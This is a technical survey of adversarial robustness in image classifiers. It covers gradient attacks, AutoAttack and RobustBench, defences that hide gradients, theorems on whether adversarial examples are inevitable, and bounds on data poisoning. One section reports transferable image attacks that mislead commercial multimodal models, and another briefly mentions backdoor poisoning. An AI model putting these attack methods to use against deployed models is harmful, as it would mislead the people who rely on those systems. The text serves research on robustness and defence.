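The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. With the common budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the total change. A common $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value or 127 levels to one. A change of 8 levels to every value has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7, so scores under the two norms are not comparable.

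*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the $\ell_\infty$ norm by the precision of digital images. An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them. This argument supports a budget of 1/255, but the larger budget of 8/255 is a convention. For handwritten digits, researchers often allow 0.25 or 0.3 because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits.

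### Searching for a harmful change

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack that takes a single step:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but thousands of them add up. The step is the best possible one only if the loss rises in a straight line, so a stronger attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the usual test:

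$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed region. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, each step is 2 levels, and a colour value was originally 100. The attack starts at a random point in the region, where this value is, say, 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109. The highest allowed value is 108, so the projection sets it to 108.

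The loss has many peaks within the region, so the attacker repeats the search from other random points. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high. They concluded that other attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better, though they accepted that an isolated higher peak could exist.

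### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Write $\hat c(x)$ for the class the model chooses and $\delta_i^A$ for the change that an attack $A$ finds for input $x_i$. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[\hat c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\;\;\le\;\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[\hat c(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\big]$$

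The left side is the true robust accuracy, and the right side is what an experimenter measures. Nobody can compute the left side by trying every change, because with 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a single photograph has about $10^{3780}$ altered versions. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and the experimenter counts the image as a success for the model in both cases.

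One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

A proof can supply a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack, but for most models there is no useful lower bound. For one small network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, the best attack leaves an accuracy of 32.64% and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so the true accuracy under attack lies between them. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

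### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Published robustness scores used to depend on how well the researchers had tuned their attacks. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth alters random square patches of the image and needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published scores.

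RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy against AutoAttack, or against a stronger attack if someone has found one. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model for the 8/255 budget is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, up from the best result of 65.87% in late 2020. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so an attacker can make it fail on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

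Robust accuracy is lower when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the top model on RobustBench reaches 42.66% at the same budget. The usual budget for ImageNet's larger photographs is only 4/255, and *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies between 26% and 64% for the robust models there.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can get a high score by disrupting the attacker's search while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a developer rounds each colour value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels, 17 apart, before passing the image to the network. With $r$ for the rounding, the chain rule gives

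$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(r(x)),y\big)=r'(x)\cdot\nabla_r\,\ell\big(f_\theta(r),y\big)$$

The rounding function is a step function, so $r'(x)$ is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore gets a gradient of zero and stays at its starting point, which makes the model look robust. But the attacker can compute the gradient as though $r'(x)$ were 1. A change of 8 levels then pushes about half of the values past the edge of a step, and the rounding enlarges each of those changes to 17 levels.

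Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 and called it "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the defences used steps with no useful gradient, like the rounding above, so they replaced those steps with smooth approximations. Others made random choices at each prediction, so they averaged the gradient over many such choices.

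Similar cases still appear on RobustBench. In each row below, researchers added a component to a robust model. MeanSparse replaces a network's internal values with their average when they are close to it. The neural ODE block passes the features through a differential equation designed to settle at a stable point. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Component added | Without it | With it, against AutoAttack | With it, against the best known attack |
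|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each component seemed to improve robustness until someone attacked it specifically. The stronger attack on MeanSparse used a smooth approximation, and the one on the neural ODE block included adversarial examples computed on the original model. The apparent gains disappeared under these attacks, but the components may not have made the original models less robust, since those models faced fewer attacks.

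Researchers now expect a new defence to withstand attacks that use full knowledge of the model and the defence, run for many steps and restart several times. AutoAttack is the minimum test, and an unusual defence should also be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. *RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark* explains that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. Its leaderboard therefore excludes models that make random choices or solve an optimisation problem at each prediction, because these features mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Even adaptive tests can be too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively.

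A model's gradient may be hidden if an attack that uses gradients does worse than one that doesn't, or if accuracy stays above the level of guessing however large the attack's budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, checks for a gap between the two kinds of attack before it runs the full tests. Smooth progress during an attack is less informative. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the loss and the direction of the gradient at each step of attacks on small networks that classify clothing. Both looked similar for two networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

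### Where norms stop working

The definition assumes that the correct class of $x+\delta$ is still $c$, which fails if the budget is too large. When the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model has to give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper reported 70% at a budget of 0.7, having tested only a single-step attack. Smaller budgets can also allow changes to the correct class. Changing a few pixels can close a gap in a handwritten 3 and make it an 8, and a model that kept its answer under every change of that size would be wrong about the 8.

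A visible sticker fails the definition because it changes a few pixels by too much, even though people still recognise the object. A five-by-five-pixel sticker covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change 75 colour values by nearly the full range. The $\ell_2$ norm of that change can be as high as 8.7, while the usual budget is 0.5. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread a real stop sign by putting black and white stickers on it. The altered sign is not an adversarial example under either norm, but stickers are a more realistic attack on a road sign than a faint change to every pixel.

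In a black image with a vertical white line one pixel wide, shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes 64 pixels by the full range, for an $\ell_2$ norm of 13.9. Erasing the line changes only 32 pixels, for a norm of 9.8. The norm is therefore larger for a shift that a person would hardly notice than for removing the only object in the picture. Small rotations have the same problem, and Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating and shifting photographs was enough to fool standard classifiers. For these attacks, researchers can set the budget in degrees and pixels of movement. An attacker then chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so an experimenter can try a fine grid of combinations. A failed search is then much better evidence of robustness than it is when the attacker can change every pixel separately.

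Text has no equivalent of a faint change. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it replaces every word, so counting edits doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Measuring the distance between the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model doesn't work either, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and their lists can lie close together. Researchers instead restrict the attacker to synonyms or spelling mistakes, or have people or another model judge whether the meaning is the same. The robust accuracy they measure depends on the quality of those judgements.

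Norms remain in use largely because a computer can check exactly whether a change is within the allowed region and project it back if it is not. Norm-based tests work best for detecting failure. If a model misclassifies a photograph after a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, nearly everyone would recognise the mistake. A model that passes the test may still fail when a sticker is added to the scene.

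### What an explanation has to account for

Standard networks almost always have adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs, which is why the ordinary network on RobustBench scores 0%. Linear classifiers can have them too. When Goodfellow and colleagues used their single-step attack on one that told 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

How often adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models depends on the size of the change and on how similar the models are. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. They computed the smallest changes that fooled one network and enlarged them by about two thirds. The enlarged changes fooled the other network trained on the same half 96–98% of the time. Between networks trained on different halves, they transferred 22–50% of the time, compared with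 5–8% without the enlargement. Random noise of the same size as the enlarged changes caused error rates below 3%.

How the models were trained also affects whether an attack built on one works on another. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of images correctly without any attack. It still classified 86.0% correctly when the attack was built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, but only 64.2% when the attack was built on an independently trained robust copy.

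To a person, the change usually looks like noise. Even for the linear classifier, where Goodfellow and colleagues could compute the worst change exactly, the pattern had no visible connection to the shapes of a 3 or a 7. But it isn't random. Random changes push the output up about as often as down and mostly cancel out, so training on them gives little protection. When they trained a digit classifier on images with random noise, its error under the single-step attack was 86–90%, close to the 89.4% without such training. Training on the attack's own examples cut the error to 17.9%.

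That improvement can be limited to the type of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on single-step examples with a large budget had no resistance to attacks that take repeated steps. Training against the repeated-step attack also improves robustness to many other attacks with the same norm, as the RobustBench scores show, but the best models still fail on many images.

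### Large multimodal models

Adversarial examples still fool recent models that take both images and text. In October 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* showed GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary web interfaces. These examples were selected, so they don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured the success rates of an attack prepared without seeing the models' weights or querying them. They computed the attack on three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images with captions, and relied on it transferring to the other models. For each picture, they computed a change that moved its CLIP features towards those of an unrelated target picture and its captions. They then asked commercial and open-weight models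 to describe the changed picture. The table gives success rates in percent for three $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Average | 47.7 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

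A language model scored the similarity between each description and the model's description of the target picture from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. This threshold is fairly lenient, but the judge doesn't seem to have counted unrelated descriptions as matches. Two older attacks scored the same way succeeded only about 1% and 2% of the time on average across ten leading models. In a separate test that didn't use similarity scores, Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the original pictures. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% when they used versions altered with a budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and large enough that the change can be visible.

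More reasoning before answering did not reliably protect the models. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Some of the altered images contained faint outlines of objects from the target picture, so the changes that transfer best to these models may look less like noise than those that fool a single small classifier.

Results are harder to interpret when the attacker can change an image without limit. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) tested such images, which were meant to make models give confidently wrong descriptions. GPT-5.1 described a football match, and OpenAI's o3 described an educational display about cells. Gemini 3.0 reported corrupted static or noise, which may have been accurate.

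## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

In 2018, several groups published proofs that, under certain assumptions, every classifier must have adversarial examples, regardless of its design or training. If photographs met those assumptions, no complete defence could exist. The simplest version assumes that the inputs spread over a high-dimensional space in which volume concentrates, and that the classifier gets a non-negligible share of them wrong. Almost every input then lies close to an error.

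### Concentration on a sphere

The unit sphere in $n$ dimensions is the set of all lists of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a random point on it, each squared number averages $1/n$, so a typical number has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has $n=3{,}072$ colour values, which makes the typical size about 0.018. If we treat one of the numbers as a height, the poles are at 1 and −1, but nearly all points lie within a few hundredths of the equator. The same is true whichever direction we measure height in. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Almost every point on such a sphere is close to any set that covers a fair share of it.

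Suppose a set covers the southern half of the sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known bound on the share of the sphere that lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from this set, measured along the surface:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big)$$

For $n=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponential is about $\exp(-15.4)$, or 2 in 10 million, and the factor in front lowers this to 1.3 in 10 million. The result holds whatever the set's shape, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that any other set of the same size has at least as many points within a given distance.

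A useful classifier is wrong much less than half the time. If its errors cover 1% of the sphere, they are hardest to reach when they form a round cap at one pole. Points' heights above the equator are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the cap starts 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.042. Half of all points are within about 0.042 of the cap, and all but 1.3 in 10 million are within about 0.142. Cutting the errors from half the sphere to 1% therefore adds only 0.042 to these distances. To keep the errors 0.1 away from a typical point, the classifier could be wrong on only about 1.5 points in 100 million.

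These distances are small relative to the sphere, but not compared with the budgets researchers use. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 27.7, and 4.2% of that is about 1.2, more than twice the usual budget of 0.5. If images were evenly spread over a sphere of that size, and a classifier's errors covered 1% of it but were arranged to be near as few images as possible, only about 9% of images would be within the budget of an error. So even if its assumptions held, the argument would not explain why ordinary networks fail on nearly every image.

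### Data that really do lie on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, created data for which the first premise is true. Their points lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that it gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ their share of that sphere, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For any classifier, $d(E)$ can be at most about

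$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the 1% example.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Errors can be this rare and still this close because, under the bound, even an error rate of 1 in 10 million limits the average distance to about 0.23. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the bound.

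The second premise can fail even here, because a classifier can avoid all errors by measuring a point's distance from the centre. A simple network that computes a weighted sum of squares learned this rule perfectly when Gilmer and colleagues gave it new points throughout training. When they limited it to a million training points, most of its 500 coefficients ended up outside the correct range. Its estimated error rate was around $10^{-20}$, but it still had adversarial examples.

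*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to classify the spheres robustly, using the distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart, so points on the inner sphere are closer to each other than points on the outer one, and a small change to one point does not alter this. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model with the sphere's rotational symmetry built in would have no adversarial examples. So on this data, adversarial examples are unavoidable only for a classifier that makes some errors.

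### Theorems about images

Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that they come from a generative model. This is a function $g$ that turns a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. They also assume that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest case, changing $z$ by some amount changes the picture by at most $L$ times as much. If $r(x)$ is the smallest change to a picture $x$ that alters the classifier's label, and no class makes up more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier

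$$\Pr\big[r(x)\le\eta\big]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For $\eta=2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83. Whether a change of $2L$ is small depends on $d$. If we scale the pictures to a typical norm of $\sqrt d$ and take $L=1$, a change of 2 is 20% of that norm for $d=100$ but 2% for $d=10{,}000$. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of these changes, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

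Shafahi and colleagues work directly with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point in a cube with $n$ dimensions. They describe each class $c$ by its density, and write $U_c$ for the highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class. Then, under the $\ell_2$ norm, the probability that a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ is at least

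$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If a class fills half the cube evenly, $U_c=2$, and a budget of 1 reaches more than 99.9% of its images. But $U_c$ can be enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a class stayed in the lower half of its range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. Even a budget of 10, 20 times the usual one, can offset a $U_c$ of only about $10^{274}$. Real classes are probably more tightly packed than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

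The result is also weak for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most robustness tests use. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for $U_c=1$, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof could not fix this in general, because if images were evenly spread over the cube and the class depended only on whether one particular pixel value was above one half, a change of 8/255 could alter the class of only about 6% of images.

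Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples arise because images have many dimensions. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the $\ell_2$ norm of every image, and they prove that it also doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the larger images are no easier to attack relative to their norm. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the proof predicts. But a network for enlarged digits with 3,136 values was far more robust than one for CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' greater complexity, which spreads them more widely through the cube. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but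 the limit depends on the data, the norm and the size of the change an attacker may make.

Some of these theorems can also count correct answers as failures. Gilmer and colleagues count only wrong answers, but Fawzi and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues count any small change that makes the classifier assign an image to a different class, even if the new class is correct. If images of cats and dogs filled the cube evenly, most cat images would lie close to the true boundary, and a small change could turn one into an image of a dog, much as changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A perfect classifier would then correctly change its answer, and the theorem would count that as a failure.

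### Whether photographs concentrate

One way to test the geometric explanation on real images is to look for a set that contains, say, 1% of them but has few others nearby. A classifier that made all its errors in such a set would be robust, so if one exists, geometry alone can't make adversarial examples unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues found one for handwritten digits. Images of digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers cut off the 1% at one end of a direction with high variation. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a convolutional network with a similar error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the network's errors were about five times closer than they needed to be.

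Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of search into a method for measuring the concentration of any data set, and proved that its estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. They found that the best networks at the time were much less robust than concentration allows. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) objected that their search was heuristic, so it was unclear how close the estimates were to the true limit, and proposed a more accurate method. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the improved estimates strengthened the original conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers. That paper argues that a realistic limit must take into account the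 labels as well as the images.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real networks. They trained two generative models with $d=100$, one on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table shows the size of the change that was enough to alter the label for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of a typical image's norm. In the last column, the changed image also had to be one that the generative model could produce.

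| Data and network | Upper limit from the theorem | Any change | Change within the model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10 | 0.020 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Changes 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit fooled the ordinary Wide ResNet. Adversarial training made the network ten times more robust, but changes 50 times smaller than the limit still fooled it. Fawzi and colleagues think their limit is too generous because they estimated the generative model's smoothness cautiously. A tighter limit might narrow the gap, but the improvement from adversarial training shows that the data did not make the ordinary network's weakness unavoidable.

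The assumption of a smooth generative model may also be wrong. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) points out that the theorem needs different classes to lie close together in the space of $z$. It would not apply if separate functions generated the cat and dog images, with a gap between the two sets. The deep learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

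### One proof for two kinds of attack

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the argument to any concentrated space, which includes spheres, cubes, normal distributions and many other spaces. The proof has two steps, as in the 1% example. A small change moves at least half of the inputs to an error, and a further small change moves almost all of them to one.

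They then applied the same idea to poisoning by treating a whole training set as a single point. The distance between two training sets of $m$ samples is the number of samples in which they differ. Suppose a learning algorithm gets a particular input wrong for a share $\delta$ of all clean training sets that chance might produce. Because the samples are drawn independently, this space is concentrated, and the share of training sets more than $b$ replacements away from a bad one is at most

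$$\frac{e^{-b^2/m}}{\delta},\qquad\text{which equals }\gamma\text{ when}\qquad b=\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

Suppose an algorithm trained on 50,000 samples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would misclassify a particular image for 1% of clean training sets. By replacing at most 679 samples, or 1.4%, an attacker could make it misclassify that image for 99% of them. With a billion samples, the attacker would have to replace at most about 96,000, or 0.01%. The number of replacements grows with the square root of the training set's size, so the share replaced shrinks as the set grows. Every replacement has a correct label and could have occurred naturally, so checking the samples one at a time would reveal nothing false.

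This attacker is unrealistically powerful. They see the entire training set before choosing what to replace, know the learning algorithm, and can search every possible training set for a bad one nearby. The algorithm also has to be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows how to carry out attacks based on concentration in polynomial time, without searching every possible training set. The formula gives a number of replacements that is always enough, but real attacks may need far fewer. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with a near-constant number of documents, but theirs was a different kind of attack because they added documents with a trigger.

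The two results of Mahloujifar and colleagues share a method of proof, but this is weak evidence that adversarial examples and poisoning have a common cause. The result on adversarial examples depends on how the inputs are distributed, and the measurements above suggest that photographs concentrate too little for it to explain much. The poisoning result depends on how training sets are distributed, and these concentrate whenever the samples are independent, regardless of what the samples are. A model could therefore resist small input changes and still be easy to poison, or the reverse. In both attacks, an adversary can make a system that rarely fails by chance fail almost always.

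### Human vision

People sort photographs into classes too, so a theorem about every classifier also covers them. If photographs met the assumptions of Fawzi and colleagues with a large $d$, small changes would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either such changes exist or smooth generative models with many dimensions describe natural images poorly. Their limit of 10% for CIFAR-10 is loose enough to avoid a contradiction, since a change of that size might well confuse a person.

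People do not seem to be completely immune to adversarial examples. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. The alterations, which were designed to fool a group of image networks and changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, made people choose the wrong class more often. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels.

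These effects are much weaker than a network's failures. People preferred one of two nearly identical pictures when forced to choose, whereas a network may confidently call a panda a dog. But nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the experimenters had to use changes that transferred from artificial networks. Transferred changes are less effective than direct attacks even against networks, so these experiments may overestimate human robustness. The comparison is also partly circular, because the correct label of an altered photograph is whatever people say it is. If a faint change made everybody see a dog, researchers would label the picture a dog rather than count an error.

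Human vision is good evidence that some system can classify natural images robustly under perturbations of the usual sizes. It does not show whether a deep network can learn to do so from labelled photographs, or how much data and computation that would take.

### Networks with random weights

Another line of research makes no assumptions about the images and studies networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The simplest case is a single unit $f(x)=w\cdot x$, which puts $x$ in one of two classes depending on the sign of the output. If the $n$ weights are independent with a variance of 1, the output is typically about as large as $\|x\|$, while the gradient, which is just $w$, has a length of about $\sqrt n$. The smallest change that flips the sign is then

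$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}\approx\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt n}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 1.8% of its norm. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that the same is true, up to logarithmic factors, of deep, fully connected networks whose layers get narrower. Bubeck and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues, and Montanari and Wu then weakened the condition on width.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) later used a symmetry to reduce the problem for convolutional networks to concentration. Rotating the input to a random first layer has the same effect on the probabilities as drawing new weights. A fixed image and a random network are therefore equivalent to a randomly rotated image and a fixed network, and the rotated images are evenly spread over a concentrated space. If every activation function is odd, meaning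 that $\sigma(-x)=-\sigma(x)$, the network's output is positive for half of the rotated images and negative for the other half, so nearly every one is close to an image whose output has the opposite sign. Real photographs are not evenly spread, but the random weights provide the even spread that this proof needs.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* also shows how to find the change. With high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$, the gradient's length is at least some constant $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Moving that far against the output therefore changes it by at least

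$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a$$

which is enough to flip its sign. For typical images, this distance is again of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt n$.

| Result | Type of network | Condition on width | How to find the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham, 2020 | Fully connected | Each layer narrower than the last | Gradient descent in small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected, two layers | Less than exponential in the input's dimension | One gradient step |
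| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu, 2023 | Fully connected | None | A step along the gradient |
| Daniely, 2025 | Convolutional | No upper limit | No method given |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026 | Convolutional | Must not grow too much between layers | One gradient step |

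Most of these proofs treat the number of layers as a constant, so they may not apply to very deep networks. Daniely's theorem for odd activations allows any depth and requires only the first layer to be convolutional and random. For the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, his proof again requires constant depth. The 2026 paper requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, though its authors expect a similar proof to work for ReLU.

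The size of the change in Daniely's theorem depends on the number of channels, which is the number of values the input has at each position (three for a colour photograph). With four channels, his formula guarantees nothing unless the change is larger than the image itself, so it is informative only for inputs with many more channels.

A larger problem with the proofs is that they concern random networks, which cannot classify anything. Such a network's output for a photograph depends on random weights, and an "adversarial example" is only an input that changes the output's sign. Training removes the symmetry that the proofs rely on by fitting the weights to particular images. It can also move the output for those images further from zero, which would make the sign harder to flip, or increase the gradient, which would make it easier.

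Trained networks can be far more fragile than these theorems require. The ordinary Wide ResNet that Fawzi and colleagues tested changed its answer for a quarter of images after a perturbation of 0.02% of the norm, about 90 times smaller than the 1.8% for a single random unit. The comparison is rough, because the theorems leave out constant factors and the network has ten classes instead of two. Still, random weights are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and theorists have begun to study the bias of gradient training.

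## Explanations based on what networks learn

The cause probably lies in what networks learn, because neither the geometry of images nor random weights can explain why trained networks fail so easily. Researchers have looked for the cause in the networks' arithmetic, the training data, gradient training, and how networks represent features and classes. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

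### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that highly nonlinear networks might contain tiny pockets of error, scattered among the correct answers like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues later argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ and chooses a class by its sign. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst choice is $\delta=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which makes every value push the score the same way. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, weights that all have a size of 0.01, and a budget of 8/255. The worst change and a typical change with random signs then move the score by

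$$3{,}072\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.96\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{3{,}072}\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.017$$

When the signs of the pixel changes are random, most of their effects on the score cancel. The worst-case change is no larger at any pixel, but it moves the score 55 times as far.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit in the direction of their single-step attack, the network's scores changed almost linearly. The network also kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of step sizes, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An average of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples made for it, so the quirks of individual networks could not be the main cause of the errors.

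Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples made for it, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network. However, it was poor at recognising ordinary variations of the digits, and the researchers failed to train deeper RBF networks well.

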